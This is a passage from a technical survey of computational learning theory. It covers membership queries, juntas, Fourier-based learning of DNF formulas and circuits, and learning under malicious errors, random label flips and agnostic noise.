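To find all the relevant variables, the learner draws a random sample and looks for two examples that have different labels but agree on every relevant variable found so far. Some variable on which they differ must be relevant, and a binary search finds it. When no such pair remains, a function of the variables found fits the whole sample, so the consistent-hypothesis bound applies.

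For a k-junta over n variables, this takes at most k searches of about log₂ n queries each. For a 10-junta over 100 variables, 70 queries are enough, along with the 15,000 or so random examples mentioned earlier. Without queries, trying every set of ten variables could take eight years. Functions of log₂ n variables can be learned in polynomial time with queries. If learning with errors is as hard as cryptographers assume, the 2026 hardness result shows that random examples alone are not enough to do this, so membership queries make more classes learnable.

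### Other classes that become learnable

Researchers have used membership queries to learn several more classes in polynomial time:

- **Horn sentences.** These are CNF formulas in which each clause has at most one literal without a negation, so that a clause can express a rule such as "if A and B, then C".
- **Read-twice DNF formulas.** Thomas Hancock showed that DNF formulas are learnable if each variable occurs at most twice.
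- **Decision trees.** Bshouty gave an algorithm for functions that have both a small DNF and a small CNF formula, which includes all functions with small decision trees. Its answer is not itself a tree.
- **DNF formulas with k terms.** Angluin's first algorithm took time polynomial in n^k. Blum and Steven Rudich reduced this to a polynomial in n and 2^k, which allows log n terms. The lower bound in *Tight Bounds on Proper Equivalence Query Learning of DNF*, described earlier, shows that the queries are essential if the learner must propose DNF formulas.

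The doubling trick does not extend the result for monotone formulas to all DNF formulas, because the learner may ask questions that have no answer. In the mail rule, the trick replaces NOT x3 with a new variable z3. A learner for monotone formulas may then ask about an input in which x3 and z3 are both 1, but no message fits that description.

This problem can be avoided for formulas with three occurrences of each variable. Angluin and Kharitonov explain how for CNF formulas in *When Won't Membership Queries Help?* (1991). They give each occurrence of a variable its own copy and add clauses that make the first copy imply the second, the second imply the third, and so on back to the first. Each copy then occurs three times, and the formula is false whenever the copies disagree, so the answer to any question about such an input is 0. A learner for these formulas would therefore learn all CNF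 formulas, and swapping the labels gives the same result for DNF.

### Why queries do not help with general DNF formulas

Angluin and Kharitonov used a similar check to show that membership queries do not help in learning general CNF and DNF formulas in polynomial time.

In a digital signature scheme, the owner of a secret key can sign messages, and anyone can check the signatures with a public key. The scheme is unforgeable if nobody without the secret key can sign a new message, even after seeing signatures on many messages of their choice. Unforgeable schemes exist if some one-way function is hard to invert even for polynomial-size circuits.

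**A CNF formula can check a signature.** Checking a signature is a short computation, and if the input includes a record of every step, short clauses can verify that each step follows from the one before. So for any CNF formula F, there is a somewhat larger CNF formula F' that is true of an input (x, signature, record) exactly when F is true of x, the signature is valid for x and the record is correct.

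A learner without membership queries can simulate one with them. Suppose an algorithm A learns CNF formulas with membership queries. Someone who has only random examples of F can create their own pair of keys, sign each example, add the record, and pass the result to A with its original label as a correct example of F'.

The simulator can answer A's queries. If the signature or the record in a query is wrong, the answer is 0. If both are right and x is one of the earlier examples, the simulator already knows the label. The only remaining case is a valid signature on a new x, which A would have to forge.

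So A learns F' without anyone answering a real query, and its predictions on signed inputs give the labels of F. If CNF formulas are learnable with queries, they are therefore also learnable without them. The same holds for DNF formulas, with the labels swapped. The argument does not apply to monotone DNF formulas, juntas or finite automata, because these classes cannot express the signature check.

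Angluin and Kharitonov's proof turns any failure of the simulation into a forger. The forger has to produce the random examples itself, so their theorem covers only distributions that small circuits can generate. The hard DNF examples made from local pseudorandom generators come from such distributions, so if those generators are secure against small circuits, queries do not make DNF formulas efficiently learnable.

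Signing also makes the inputs polynomially longer, so queries might still speed up algorithms that take more than polynomial time. In 2014, Tamon wrote that it was unclear whether queries could improve on Klivans and Servedio's running time of 2^(n^(1/3)) for DNF formulas.

### Can anyone answer the questions?

A learner's questions may be about inputs that never occur. Angluin gave the example of a system that learns to recognise tumours in X-rays, which would have to produce artificial X-rays with exactly the features it was testing. Kevin Lang and Eric Baum ran into this problem in 1992 when they had people answer a neural network's queries about handwritten characters. Many of the images the algorithm generated were hybrids that nobody could recognise.

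Valiant's version of the query partly avoids this difficulty. His algorithm for monotone formulas only removes information from examples that have occurred. The question "Is a message from an unknown sender with a link always suspicious?" makes sense to an expert. A modern membership query has to specify everything else about the message, and the combination may be absurd.

Yet much of the power of queries comes from being able to ask about unnatural inputs. Angluin and Kharitonov point out that, under the usual cryptographic assumptions, finite automata can become hard to learn again if the learner may ask only about a restricted set of inputs. Wrong answers are less of an obstacle. Angluin and colleagues showed in *Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries* (1997) that automata and decision trees remain learnable when some answers are wrong, though learning takes longer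 as the number of affected inputs grows.

The difficulty disappears when the thing to be learned is a machine that responds to any input. Fisman reports that engineers have used automata learning to analyse bank card protocols, smart card readers, botnets and old, poorly documented software. They send the system a sequence of inputs and record what it does. For equivalence queries, they compare the system with the learned model on a set of test sequences, so they may miss a difference that appears only on an untested sequence.

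## Learning when the distribution is known

Queries make learning easier by giving the learner more information. Another way to make it easier is to promise that the examples come from a particular distribution. Many of the hardness proofs described so far encode a difficult problem in the distribution, so they do not apply to the uniform distribution, where every bit is an independent fair coin flip. Researchers also study product distributions, in which the bits are independent but may be biased.

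Valiant's definition allowed no such promise, because D stood for a natural environment that nobody can describe in advance. Servedio acknowledges that fixing the distribution arguably goes against the spirit of the model. Assuming uniform inputs also means assuming that the bits are independent, which is a strong assumption. In the mail example, unknown senders rarely greet the recipient by name, so two of the three bits are correlated, and a guarantee for uniform inputs does not apply to a filter trained on real mail. Blanc, Lange and colleagues (2025), in *A Distributional-Lifting Theorem for PAC Learning*, point out that much of the complexity of real data comes from such correlations.

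Many more classes become learnable when the distribution is known. In 1987 Kearns, Li, Pitt and Valiant gave a polynomial-time algorithm for DNF formulas in which each variable occurs only once, when inputs are drawn uniformly at random. Without that condition, learning these formulas is as hard as learning all DNF formulas.

### Long terms rarely matter

On uniform inputs, an AND of t literals is true with probability 1/2^t. Deleting every term with 14 or more literals from a DNF formula with 100 terms therefore changes its value on at most about 0.6 percent of inputs, because each deleted term was true on at most one input in 16,384. But under an arbitrary distribution, a term with 50 literals might be true half the time.

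In 1990 Karsten Verbeurgt used this observation to learn DNF formulas with polynomially many terms in time n^O(log(n/ε)). A learner can list all the short terms, discard those that are true on a negative example, and repeatedly pick the term that covers the most positive examples not yet covered. If s terms can cover m positive examples, this greedy method needs only about s ln m terms, so the formula it produces is short and a polynomial number of examples is enough. The limit on term length can be proportional to log(n/ε), because the sample then probably contains no input that satisfies a longer term in the target formula.

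This is much faster than the distribution-free algorithm, which takes 2^(n^(1/3)) time, but it is still impractical because there are about 6 × 10^19 terms with 13 literals over 100 variables.

### Functions as sums of parities

A more general method comes from Fourier analysis. It is convenient here to write bits and labels as 1 and −1. The product of a set of bits is then a parity function, since it is −1 when an odd number of them are −1. Every function is a weighted sum of such products, and the weights are unique. For the majority of three bits,

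maj(x1, x2, x3) = ½x1 + ½x2 + ½x3 − ½x1x2x3.

On the input (1, 1, −1), for example, the sum is ½ + ½ − ½ + ½ = 1.

The four numbers are the function's Fourier coefficients. Each one is the average, over all inputs, of the function's value times the corresponding product. For example, the majority equals x1 on six of the eight inputs and differs from it on two, so the coefficient of x1 is (6 − 2)/8 = ½. Because the coefficients are averages, a learner can estimate any of them from uniformly random examples.

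The squares of the coefficients add up to 1 for a function with values 1 and −1. Researchers call each square the weight on its product, and they call the number of bits in a product its degree. The majority function has three quarters of its weight at degree one and the rest at degree three.

Linial, Mansour and Nisan (1993), in *Constant Depth Circuits, Fourier Transform, and Learnability*, used these facts in what is now called the low-degree algorithm:

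1. For every set of at most d variables, estimate the coefficient by averaging over the sample.
2. Add up the products, using these estimates as coefficients.
3. Predict the sign of the sum.

With d = 1, the sum for the majority is ½(x1 + x2 + x3), which has the right sign on every input even though a quarter of the weight is missing. In general, if the weight above degree d is at most ε, the average squared difference between the sum and the function is also at most ε, apart from sampling error. The difference is at least 1 wherever the sign is wrong, so at most a fraction ε of inputs get the wrong sign. The algorithm estimates about n^d coefficients, so it takes time n^O(d).

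The method depends on the distribution. If x1 and x2 were always equal, the products x1x3 and x2x3 would also be equal, and the averages could not separate their coefficients. Furst, Jackson and Smith extended the method to unknown distributions in which the bits are independent.

Linial and colleagues proved that constant-depth circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates have almost all their weight at low degree. Their proof uses Johan Håstad's switching lemma, under which a DNF formula with short terms almost certainly becomes a shallow decision tree when most of its variables are fixed at random. Applying the lemma layer by layer reduces the circuit to such a tree, which has no high-degree coefficients. If the original circuit had much weight at high degree, some of it would probably survive the random fixing, so the circuit must have little weight there.

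The algorithm learns circuits of depth d in time n^O((log(n/ε))^d), which is quasi-polynomial. If factoring is hard, Kharitonov's result, described earlier, limits how far anyone can improve this running time. The same algorithm learns any function of a fixed number of halfspaces in polynomial time for a fixed ε. It also learns every monotone function in time n^O(√n/ε).

### Finding large coefficients with queries

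The low-degree algorithm fails when the weight lies at high degree. A parity of 50 out of 100 variables has a single nonzero coefficient, which the learner would have to find among 2^100. Eyal Kushilevitz and Yishay Mansour showed how to find every large coefficient, whatever its degree, if the learner can make membership queries.

Their search first divides the sets of variables into those that contain x1 and those that do not, then divides each group by x2, and so on. At each stage, it estimates the total weight of every group and drops those with too little. For the majority, the sets with x1 and the sets without it each have a total weight of ½. Dividing by x2 gives four groups with weight ¼ each, and dividing by x3 isolates the four nonzero coefficients.

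To find all coefficients of size at least 0.1, the learner keeps the groups with weight at least 0.01. The total weight is 1, so at most 100 groups survive each stage. With 100 variables, the learner examines at most about 20,000 groups.

To estimate a group's weight after r stages, the learner needs the labels of pairs of inputs that agree on the last n − r bits but have independent random values in the first r. For each pair, it multiplies the two labels together with the bits, from both inputs, whose positions are among the first r and belong to the group's sets. The average of these products over many pairs estimates the group's weight. Random examples almost never contain such pairs, so the learner has to choose the inputs and ask for their labels.

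This search learns decision trees with s leaves in time polynomial in n, s and 1/ε. Suppose that an input reaches a leaf if x1 = 1 and x2 = −1. The function

(1 + x1)/2 × (1 − x2)/2

is 1 on those inputs and 0 on all others. Multiplied out, it has four coefficients of size ¼, whose sizes add up to 1. The same is true of every leaf, so the sizes of all the tree's coefficients add up to at most s. The coefficients smaller than ε/s then have a total weight of at most (ε/s) × s = ε, and the learner can ignore them. Its answer is the sign of a sum of parities, which is generally not a tree.

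For some DNF formulas, the sizes of the coefficients add up to an exponentially large number, so this argument fails. Jeffrey Jackson got around the problem in the 1990s by using boosting. Suppose a formula has 100 terms and is true half the time. Some term is then true at least 1/200 of the time, and the formula is true whenever that term is. A term, like a leaf, is an average of parity functions with plus or minus signs, so at least one parity function has a correlation of 1/200 or more with the formula. If the formula is true much more or much less than half the time, always giving the same answer beats chance.

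This argument works under every distribution, as boosting requires, but finding the parity is harder when the distribution is far from uniform. Jackson therefore chose a boosting method that never makes any input much more likely than it was at the start, and adapted Kushilevitz and Mansour's search to the reweighted function. The resulting algorithm learns DNF formulas with s terms in time polynomial in n, s and 1/ε.

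Vitaly Feldman later gave an efficient algorithm for all product distributions. According to *The Quantum Learning Menagerie (A survey on Quantum learning for Classical concepts)* (2026), the known efficient algorithms for DNF formulas under the uniform distribution still need queries.

### From circuit lower bounds to learners

A mod-p gate tests whether the number of 1s among its inputs is divisible by p. A single mod-2 gate can compute the parity of all n bits, and parity has all its Fourier weight at degree n. The low-degree algorithm therefore cannot learn constant-depth circuits that contain such gates. For about 25 years after Linial, Mansour and Nisan's result, nobody had a learning algorithm for these circuits.

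In *Learning Algorithms from Natural Proofs* (2016), Carmosino, Impagliazzo and colleagues found a learning algorithm for constant-depth circuits with mod-p gates, where p is prime, by using proofs that these circuits are weak. Alexander Razborov and Roman Smolensky had shown in 1987 that the circuits need nearly exponential size to compute certain simple functions. Razborov and Steven Rudich later noticed that most proofs of this kind contain an efficient test that, given the full table of a function's values, distinguishes functions that have small circuits from random functions. They called such proofs natural.

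The learner applies this test to Noam Nisan and Avi Wigderson's pseudorandom generator, built from the unknown function f. The generator uses a list of sets of seed positions, and any two sets overlap only slightly. Each output bit is the value of f on the seed bits in one set. If f is the majority of three bits and the seed is 101100, the sets {1, 2, 3}, {1, 4, 5}, {2, 4, 6} and {3, 5, 6} select 101, 110, 010 and 100, so the output is 1100. A useful generator has far more sets than seed bits.

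If f has small circuits, then each output string, read as a table of values, also belongs to a function with small circuits. The test therefore recognises that the output is not random. Nisan and Wigderson had proved that only a generator built from an easy function can fail in this way, and their proof shows how to turn the failure into a circuit for f:

1. Replace the bits of a random string with generator bits, one at a time. The test behaves differently at the two ends, so for some i, its verdict gives a clue about the i-th generator bit when the earlier ones are known.
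2. Fix all seed bits outside the i-th set. The i-th output bit is now f(x), where x stands for the bits in that set.
3. Each earlier output bit now depends on only a few bits of x, because the sets barely overlap. Queries to f can fill in small tables of these values, and the test then predicts f(x).

The prediction is only slightly better than chance, so Carmosino and colleagues first combine several copies of f into a harder function, chosen so that a slight advantage in predicting it leads to an accurate circuit for f. They call this a "play-to-lose" argument because they use a generator they know is insecure.

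A shorter generator output reduces the learning time, but its table is more complex, and the test must still recognise it. The lower bounds of Razborov and Smolensky give quasi-polynomial learning time, and bounds for fully exponential circuit size would give polynomial time. The learner needs queries, and its accuracy is guaranteed only on uniformly random inputs.

This approach cannot work for every class of circuits. Razborov and Rudich showed that no natural proof exists for a class that can compute strong pseudorandom functions. If factoring is hard enough, constant-depth threshold circuits are such a class, because they can compute Naor and Reingold's functions.

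### The junta obstacle

A junta is a function that depends on only k of its n input bits. A learner that can query the function on inputs it chooses can find those k bits by binary search. The problem is hard if the learner sees only random examples, even when the inputs are uniformly distributed. For example, if the label is the parity of the k bits, every Fourier coefficient of degree below k is zero, so the low-degree algorithm must search through about n^k sets of bits.

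In *Learning Juntas* (2003), Mossel, O'Donnell and Servedio considered this the most important open question about learning under the uniform distribution. Small DNF formulas and decision trees can compute parities of a few bits, so an efficient learner for either class must also handle juntas. Conversely, a DNF formula with k terms is close to a function of k log(k/ε) variables, because long terms are rarely satisfied. Therefore, if the number of terms grows with n, however slowly, learning DNF formulas in polynomial time is equivalent to learning juntas whose number of relevant variables grows with n.

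A plain parity is easy to learn by solving linear equations. Mossel and colleagues proved that one of two methods works for every junta:

- **Search for a nonzero coefficient of degree at most t.** This takes time about n^t. Any coefficient it finds reveals relevant variables, because a set that includes an irrelevant variable always has coefficient zero.
- **Solve linear equations.** The learner treats the label, in 0/1 notation, as a polynomial modulo 2 of degree at most k − t. This takes time about n^(ω(k − t)), where N^ω is the time for multiplying two N × N matrices and ω is about 2.37.

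For example, the function x1x2 + x3 + x4 + x5 modulo 2 has no nonzero Fourier coefficient below degree 3, but it has degree 2 as a polynomial.

To see why one method always works, suppose that f is 1 exactly half the time and has no nonzero coefficient below degree t. In 1/−1 notation, multiply f by the parity of all k relevant bits. Since the square of each bit is 1, the coefficient of each set moves to the complementary set, so the new function has degree at most k − t, and its degree modulo 2 is no higher. Modulo 2, multiplying by the parity only adds the k variables, each a term of degree 1, so f also has degree at most k − t modulo 2, unless it is a parity or the negation of one. If f is not 1 exactly half the time, Mossel and colleagues showed that it has a nonzero coefficient of degree between 1 and 2k/3.

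Setting t = ωk/(ω + 1) gives both methods a running time of about n^(0.704k). This was the first algorithm to reduce the exponent by a constant factor compared with trying every set of k variables.

Gregory Valiant (2012), in *Finding Correlations in Subquadratic Time, with Applications to Learning Parities and Juntas*, made the coefficient search faster. A product of t variables splits into two products of t/2 variables. If the full product is correlated with the label, then one half, multiplied by the label, is correlated with the other half. Finding a coefficient therefore means finding a correlated pair among about n^(t/2) lists of values. Comparing every pair would take about n^t steps. Valiant's basic idea was to add up groups of lists and compare the sums with fast matrix multiplication to find the groups that contain the pair.

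With a refined version of this idea, the search takes time n^(ωt/3). This equals the time for the linear equations when t = 3k/4, so the total is n^(ωk/4), slightly less than n^(0.6k). Both *Learning Juntas under Markov Random Fields* (2025) and *New Statistical and Computational Results for Learning Junta Distributions* (2025) give this as the fastest algorithm. There is no matching hardness result. In November 2026, *Hardness of Learning Juntas and Decision Trees from Subexponential LWE* listed hardness for uniform examples as an open question, since its proof requires a specially constructed distribution.

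Most juntas are much easier to learn than the worst case. In a monotone junta, every relevant variable has a nonzero coefficient of its own, so a learner can find them all in time polynomial in n and 2^k. The same is true of almost every randomly chosen function of k variables. For symmetric juntas, whose value depends only on how many relevant bits are 1, *Learning symmetric k-juntas in time n^o(k)* gives a running time of n^O(k/log k).

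The obstacle also depends on the bits being exactly fair. Suppose each bit is 1 with probability 0.6 and −1 with probability 0.4, so its average is 0.2. The parity of three bits then has a covariance of about 0.04 with each of them, which the learner can detect. Each further bit in the parity divides this covariance by five. Mossel and colleagues proved that, for almost every choice of biases, every relevant variable of every junta has a nonzero covariance with the junta's output. Biased inputs may therefore be easier than uniform ones, at least for small k.

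### Monotone and random formulas

The junta obstacle does not apply to monotone DNF formulas, because parities are not monotone. Valiant's 1984 question about learning these formulas from random examples is therefore worth asking again for uniform inputs. Servedio found a polynomial-time algorithm for formulas with up to 2^√(log n) terms. For polynomially many terms, the known algorithms take quasi-polynomial time. Jackson and Servedio wrote in *On Learning Random DNF Formulas Under the Uniform Distribution* (2006) that they knew of no hardness result ruling out a polynomial-time algorithm for this case.

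A statistical-query learner, like the low-degree algorithm, uses only approximate averages over the examples. *Non-Evolvability of Monotone DNF under the Uniform Distribution* (Foroughmand-Araabi, Goliaei and Golla, 2026) proved that no such learner can reach 99 percent accuracy on all monotone DNF formulas with polynomially many queries of reasonable precision. The proof needs no hardness assumption, and the result holds even if the learner has unlimited computing time. The result leaves open whether an algorithm that uses individual examples, as Gaussian elimination does, could succeed.

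Jackson and Servedio asked instead whether typical formulas are easy to learn. They chose each term at random and gave it about log t variables, where t is the number of terms, so that the formula is true on a reasonable share of inputs. Their algorithm first finds which pairs of variables occur together in some term. It then treats these pairs as the edges of a graph and looks for groups of variables that are all joined to one another. These groups correspond to terms.

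With 1,000 variables and 1,000 terms of 10 variables each, at most 9 percent of all pairs of variables occur together in a term, so the groups that form terms stand out in the graph. With a million terms of 20 variables each, a typical pair occurs together in hundreds of terms, and the groups no longer stand out. The algorithm therefore works for monotone formulas with up to n^(2−γ) terms, for any fixed γ > 0. For random formulas with negations, the limit is n^(3/2−γ) terms, and the learner cannot reach arbitrarily high accuracy.

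### From one distribution to many

In 2023 Guy Blanc, Jane Lange, Ali Malik and Li-Yang Tan extended these algorithms to distributions that a shallow decision tree divides into uniform pieces. For example, the features of mail might be correlated overall but independent within the mail from known senders and within the mail from unknown ones, so a tree of depth 1 is enough. The uniform distribution needs depth 0, and an arbitrary one may need depth n.

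Their method first learns the tree, then runs a uniform-distribution learner on each piece. To learn the tree, it needs an oracle that returns random inputs from any subset the learner names. Blanc and colleagues showed in 2025 that this first step is impossible with ordinary random examples. Even checking whether a distribution over 100 bits is uniform can take about 2^50 samples, because with fewer the learner is unlikely to see any input twice.

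Their new method tries different trees instead of learning the distribution. For each tree, it trains the uniform-distribution learner separately on the examples at each leaf. It then keeps the combination, across all the trees, that does best on fresh test examples. The correct tree is among the candidates and gives an accurate rule, so the chosen combination must be accurate too. The test examples must be fresh because a wrong tree produces pieces on which the distribution is not uniform, and there the learner may fit its training examples but fail to predict new ones.

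If the original learner takes polynomial time, the new one takes n^O(d) time for distributions of depth d, which is polynomial only when d is fixed. Blanc and colleagues also proved that the method works when the pieces come from other families, such as product distributions. However, real data may not divide into simple pieces.

A user who doubts the assumption can run a testable learner, which may refuse to answer. It must accept uniform data, and whenever it accepts, its accuracy guarantee holds even if the data are not uniform. For decision trees with s leaves, such a learner takes time n^O(log(s/ε)). It only needs to check that products of up to about log(s/ε) bits have the averages that uniform data would give, because every small tree lies between two low-degree polynomials with nearly the same average. *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (2026) adds a version that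 uses queries and outputs a tree, in time (n/ε)^O(log(s/ε)).

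## Learning from mislabelled examples

Nearly every algorithm described so far depends on correct labels. Suppose the target is x1 AND x2 and someone labels the input 0111 positive by mistake. Elimination then strikes out x1, and no later example can restore it, so the learner answers x2. Linear programming and Gaussian elimination can fail to find any solution.

Researchers mostly study three kinds of noise. In the first two, η is the probability that an example goes wrong.

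- Malicious errors, which Valiant introduced in 1985. With probability 1 − η the learner receives a genuine example. With probability η an adversary supplies any input with any label, and the adversary knows the target, the distribution and the state of the learner.
- Random flips. The inputs are always genuine, but each label is wrong with probability η, independently of everything else. The rate η is below 1/2, since at 1/2 the labels would be coin flips.
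- Agnostic learning. The pairs of input and label come from an arbitrary distribution, and there may be no rule that explains the labels. If OPT is the lowest error of any rule in the class, the learner must reach error OPT + ε.

All of these could affect a mail filter. A spammer might plant messages in its training data, a user might sometimes mislabel a message by mistake, and the user's idea of suspicious mail might be too complicated for any rule in the class to capture.

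### Errors chosen by an adversary

Valiant suspected that learning was possible only at very low rates of malicious error. Kearns and Li confirmed this for almost every concept class in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, no matter how much computing time the learner has.

Their proof uses two target rules that the learner cannot tell apart. The rules agree on an input u, which has probability 8/9, and disagree on an input v, which has probability 1/9. With η = 0.1, genuine examples of v make up 0.9 × 1/9 = 10 percent of the data. The adversary always sends v with the wrong label, which adds another 10 percent. The learner therefore sees v labelled 1 as often as 0 under either rule. Whichever label it chooses for v, its error is 11 percent under one of the two rules.

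In general v has probability η/(1 − η), so a learner can guarantee error ε only if η is at most ε/(1 + ε). For 5 percent error, the limit on η is about 4.8 percent. If the hypothesis labels v by a coin toss, it is wrong there only half the time, which gives the bound 2ε/(1 + 2ε) that Servedio quotes. Both bounds are roughly proportional to ε when ε is small.

Efficient learners usually fall well short of this limit. Kearns and Li showed how to make any efficient learner tolerate some malicious error by running it many times. For example, the learner for conjunctions over 100 variables needs about 2,290 examples. At an error rate of 0.34 percent, about one sample of that size in 2,300 contains no errors. After several thousand runs on separate samples, at least one run has probably had clean data, and testing the resulting hypotheses on fresh examples will find a good one. In general, the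 method tolerates an error rate of about log(s)/s, where s is the number of examples the learner needs. According to Servedio, improving on this without assumptions about the distribution seems quite hard for any nontrivial class.

Kearns and Li linked the difficulty of learning conjunctions to set cover, an NP-hard problem. Each literal in a conjunction rejects some of the negative examples, but it also rejects some positive ones. The learner must find literals that together reject nearly all the negatives while rejecting as few positives as possible, which is a version of set cover. Kearns and Li proved that tolerating close to the optimal error rate, when the learner must output a conjunction, is at least as hard as improving on the known approximation algorithms for set cover. For functions that depend only on how many input bits are 1, however, they gave an efficient learner that tolerates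 the optimal rate.

A malicious adversary corrupts examples picked at random. A "nasty" adversary also chooses which examples to corrupt, so it could delete every example that reveals an important case. Blanc, Huang and colleagues proved in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) that the two kinds of adversary are equivalent for efficient distribution-free learning. The equivalence does not hold when the distribution is fixed.

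### Random flips

Random flips do much less damage because nobody can aim them. Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, showed that choosing the rule with the fewest disagreements works for any flip rate below 1/2. A rule with error d disagrees with a noisy label either because the rule is wrong and the label right, or the other way round. This happens with probability

d(1 − η) + (1 − d)η = η + d(1 − 2η).

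At a flip rate of 10 percent, the target disagrees with 10 percent of the labels, while a rule with 5 percent error disagrees with 14 percent. A large enough sample shows the difference. For a finite set of rules H,

m = 2 ln(2|H|/δ) / (ε²(1 − 2η)²)

examples are enough. For conjunctions over 100 variables, with 95 percent accuracy and 99 percent confidence, that is about 144,000, against 2,290 with clean labels.

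Angluin and Laird also showed that finding the rule with the fewest disagreements is intractable in general. They avoided this problem for k-CNF formulas by using a special algorithm. Kearns developed a general method in *Efficient Noise-Tolerant Learning from Statistical Queries* by asking what a learner could do without looking at individual examples.

### Correcting an average

In Kearns's statistical query model, the learner specifies a property of labelled examples and a tolerance α, and receives an estimate, accurate to within α, of the probability that a random example has that property. The property must be quick to test, and 1/α must be at most polynomial. If the labels are correct, such a query can be answered by averaging over a sample.

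With noisy labels the average is wrong, but by a predictable amount. Take the target x1 AND x2 again. To decide whether x2 belongs in the conjunction, the learner asks how often x2 is 0 in an example with label 1. Let q be the probability that x2 is 0, whatever the label, and p the probability that x2 is 0 and the correct label is 1. The noisy data show label 1 in two situations, when a correct 1 survives and when a correct 0 flips. The observed frequency p' is therefore

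p' = (1 − η)p + η(q − p),

and solving for p gives

p = (p' − ηq)/(1 − 2η).

The learner can measure q without looking at labels. Suppose that η = 0.1, that x2 is 0 in 40 percent of inputs, and that p' is 0.04. Then p = (0.04 − 0.04)/0.8 = 0, so every example with x2 = 0 that was labelled positive was mislabelled, and the learner keeps x2. If x3 is also 0 in 40 percent of inputs but p' is 0.12, then p = 0.1, and the learner drops x3.

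The same correction works for every statistical query. On some inputs, the label doesn't affect whether the example has the property, so the noise has no effect. On the others, which have total probability q, flipping the label changes whether the example has the property, and the formula above applies.

Dividing by 1 − 2η magnifies sampling errors. At a flip rate of 10 percent they grow by a factor of 1.25, and a somewhat larger sample makes up for this. At 45 percent they grow tenfold, and the learner needs a hundred times as many examples. This growth is polynomial in 1/(1 − 2η), so Kearns concluded that any class that is efficiently learnable from statistical queries is efficiently learnable at any flip rate below 1/2. The learner doesn't have to know the rate, because it can run once with each value in a fine grid and keep the hypothesis that disagrees least with the noisy data. The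 rate doesn't have to be constant either. If errors come in bursts, the learner can shuffle its examples, provided that the bursts are independent of the inputs.

Most of the algorithms in the earlier sections need only averages, though some have to be reworked. The low-degree algorithm works unchanged. Rivest's greedy algorithm for decision lists has to look for conditions where almost all of the matching examples, rather than all of them, have the same label. Halfspaces took longer, because linear programming fails when the inequalities contradict each other. In the 1990s Avrim Blum, Alan Frieze, Ravi Kannan and Santosh Vempala found a different polynomial-time algorithm that fits Kearns's model. Everything the polynomial method can learn is therefore learnable with randomly flipped labels in about the same time.

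### Why parity escapes

Gaussian elimination learns parity functions by adding equations together, and each addition brings in more errors. If a correct equation scores 1 and a wrong one scores −1, the average score at a flip rate of 10 percent is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. A sum of equations is right when an even number of them are wrong, which is when the product of their scores is 1. Since the errors are independent, the average product for 20 equations is 0.8^20, or about 0.0115. The sum is right with probability (1 + 0.0115)/2, which is only about 0.506.

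With 100 variables, isolating one unknown takes a sum of about 50 equations, and the average score falls to 0.000014. A majority vote could still recover the answer, but it would need billions of such sums, and the number needed grows exponentially with n.

Kearns proved unconditionally that no efficient learner can learn parities from statistical queries, even on uniform inputs. The proof bounds how much the correct answer to a single query varies from one parity function to another. For a randomly chosen parity, the labels of any two different inputs (other than the all-zeros input) are independent coin flips. The answer to the query is an average over 2^n pairwise independent terms, so its variance is at most 1/2^(n+2).

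So the answer to a query is almost the same for nearly every parity. With n = 100 and a tolerance of 0.001, Chebyshev's inequality implies that one fixed reply is acceptable for all but a fraction of 2 × 10^−25 of the parities. After a million queries answered this way, nearly all 2^100 parities are still possible. Any two of them differ on half of all inputs, so no hypothesis can be close to more than one.

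Parities on n variables have VC dimension n, so about n random examples determine the target, but learning them takes exponentially many statistical queries. The VC dimension therefore doesn't determine how many queries a class requires. Blum and colleagues later showed that this number depends on how many nearly uncorrelated functions the class contains.

These theorems apply only to learners that work with averages. Blum, Adam Kalai and Hal Wasserman found a faster method that uses individual examples, in *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model*. *Strongly Refuting Semirandom Linear Systems in Subexponential Time* (2026) explains the main idea, which is to isolate an unknown by adding as few equations as possible. With uniform inputs of 100 bits, it could work like this:

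1. Divide the bits into five blocks of 20, and collect about 5 million examples.
2. Sort the examples by their first block. There are 2^20, or about a million, possible values. For each value, pick one example and add it to all the others that share it. The first block of every sum is then zero.
3. Do the same for the second, third and fourth blocks. Each round uses up about a million examples and doubles the number of equations in a sum, so about a million sums of 16 equations remain.
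4. Look for a sum whose last block contains a single 1. Its label is a vote on whether that bit belongs to the parity.

If an equation scores 1 when right and −1 when wrong, a sum of 16 equations has an average score of 0.8^16, or 0.028, so it is right 51.4 percent of the time. A majority vote among 10,000 such sums, each from a fresh batch of examples, is right more than 99 percent of the time. This takes fewer than 10^11 examples, while trying every parity would mean testing 10^30 functions.

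Larger blocks mean fewer rounds and less noise, but they require more examples. The best compromise uses about (log n)/2 blocks, so that each sum contains only about √n equations. The running time is then 2^O(n/log n), which Servedio gave as the fastest known in November 2025. *Learning Latent Algebraic Structure from Ambiguous Set Observations* (2026) still assumes that no polynomial-time algorithm solves the problem.

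The small saving in the exponent was enough to show that some classes are efficiently learnable when labels are randomly flipped but not from statistical queries. One example is the class of parities that involve only the first k bits, where k is log n × log log n. A learner using statistical queries needs about 2^k = n^(log log n) steps, which is more than polynomial. Blum, Kalai and Wasserman's algorithm takes 2^O(k/log k) steps, which is polynomial in n.

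### Evolution as a learner

Valiant later proposed a model of Darwinian evolution that restricts the learner even further. An organism's genome encodes a function, such as when to produce a certain protein, and its fitness is how often that function agrees with the ideal one for its environment. Each generation produces a polynomial number of mutants, and selection favours those that do better on a limited number of experiences. The genome does not record the individual experiences. In 2008 Vitaly Feldman proved that a class can evolve in this way exactly when an efficient learner can learn it from correlational queries, which report only how well a proposed function agrees with the target. Kearns's theorem therefore implies that parities cannot evolve. Feldman later showed that even conjunctions cannot evolve under every distribution. Training a neural network by averaged gradients also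 relies on approximate averages.

### When no rule fits

Agnostic learning, in which the learner only has to match the best available rule, is harder than it looks. Kearns, Robert Schapire and Linda Sellie proved in the 1990s that an efficient agnostic learner for conjunctions could also be used to learn DNF formulas efficiently.

As in Jackson's algorithm, the case that matters is a formula that is true half the time. If it has 100 terms, one of them is true at least 0.5 percent of the time. Used alone as a rule, this conjunction is wrong only on the positive examples it misses, which are at most 49.5 percent of all inputs. An agnostic learner for conjunctions with ε = 0.25 percent must then have an error of at most 49.75 percent. That makes it a weak learner for the formula under every distribution, so boosting makes it accurate. The labels contain no errors, and the "noise" is the part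 of the formula that one conjunction cannot express.

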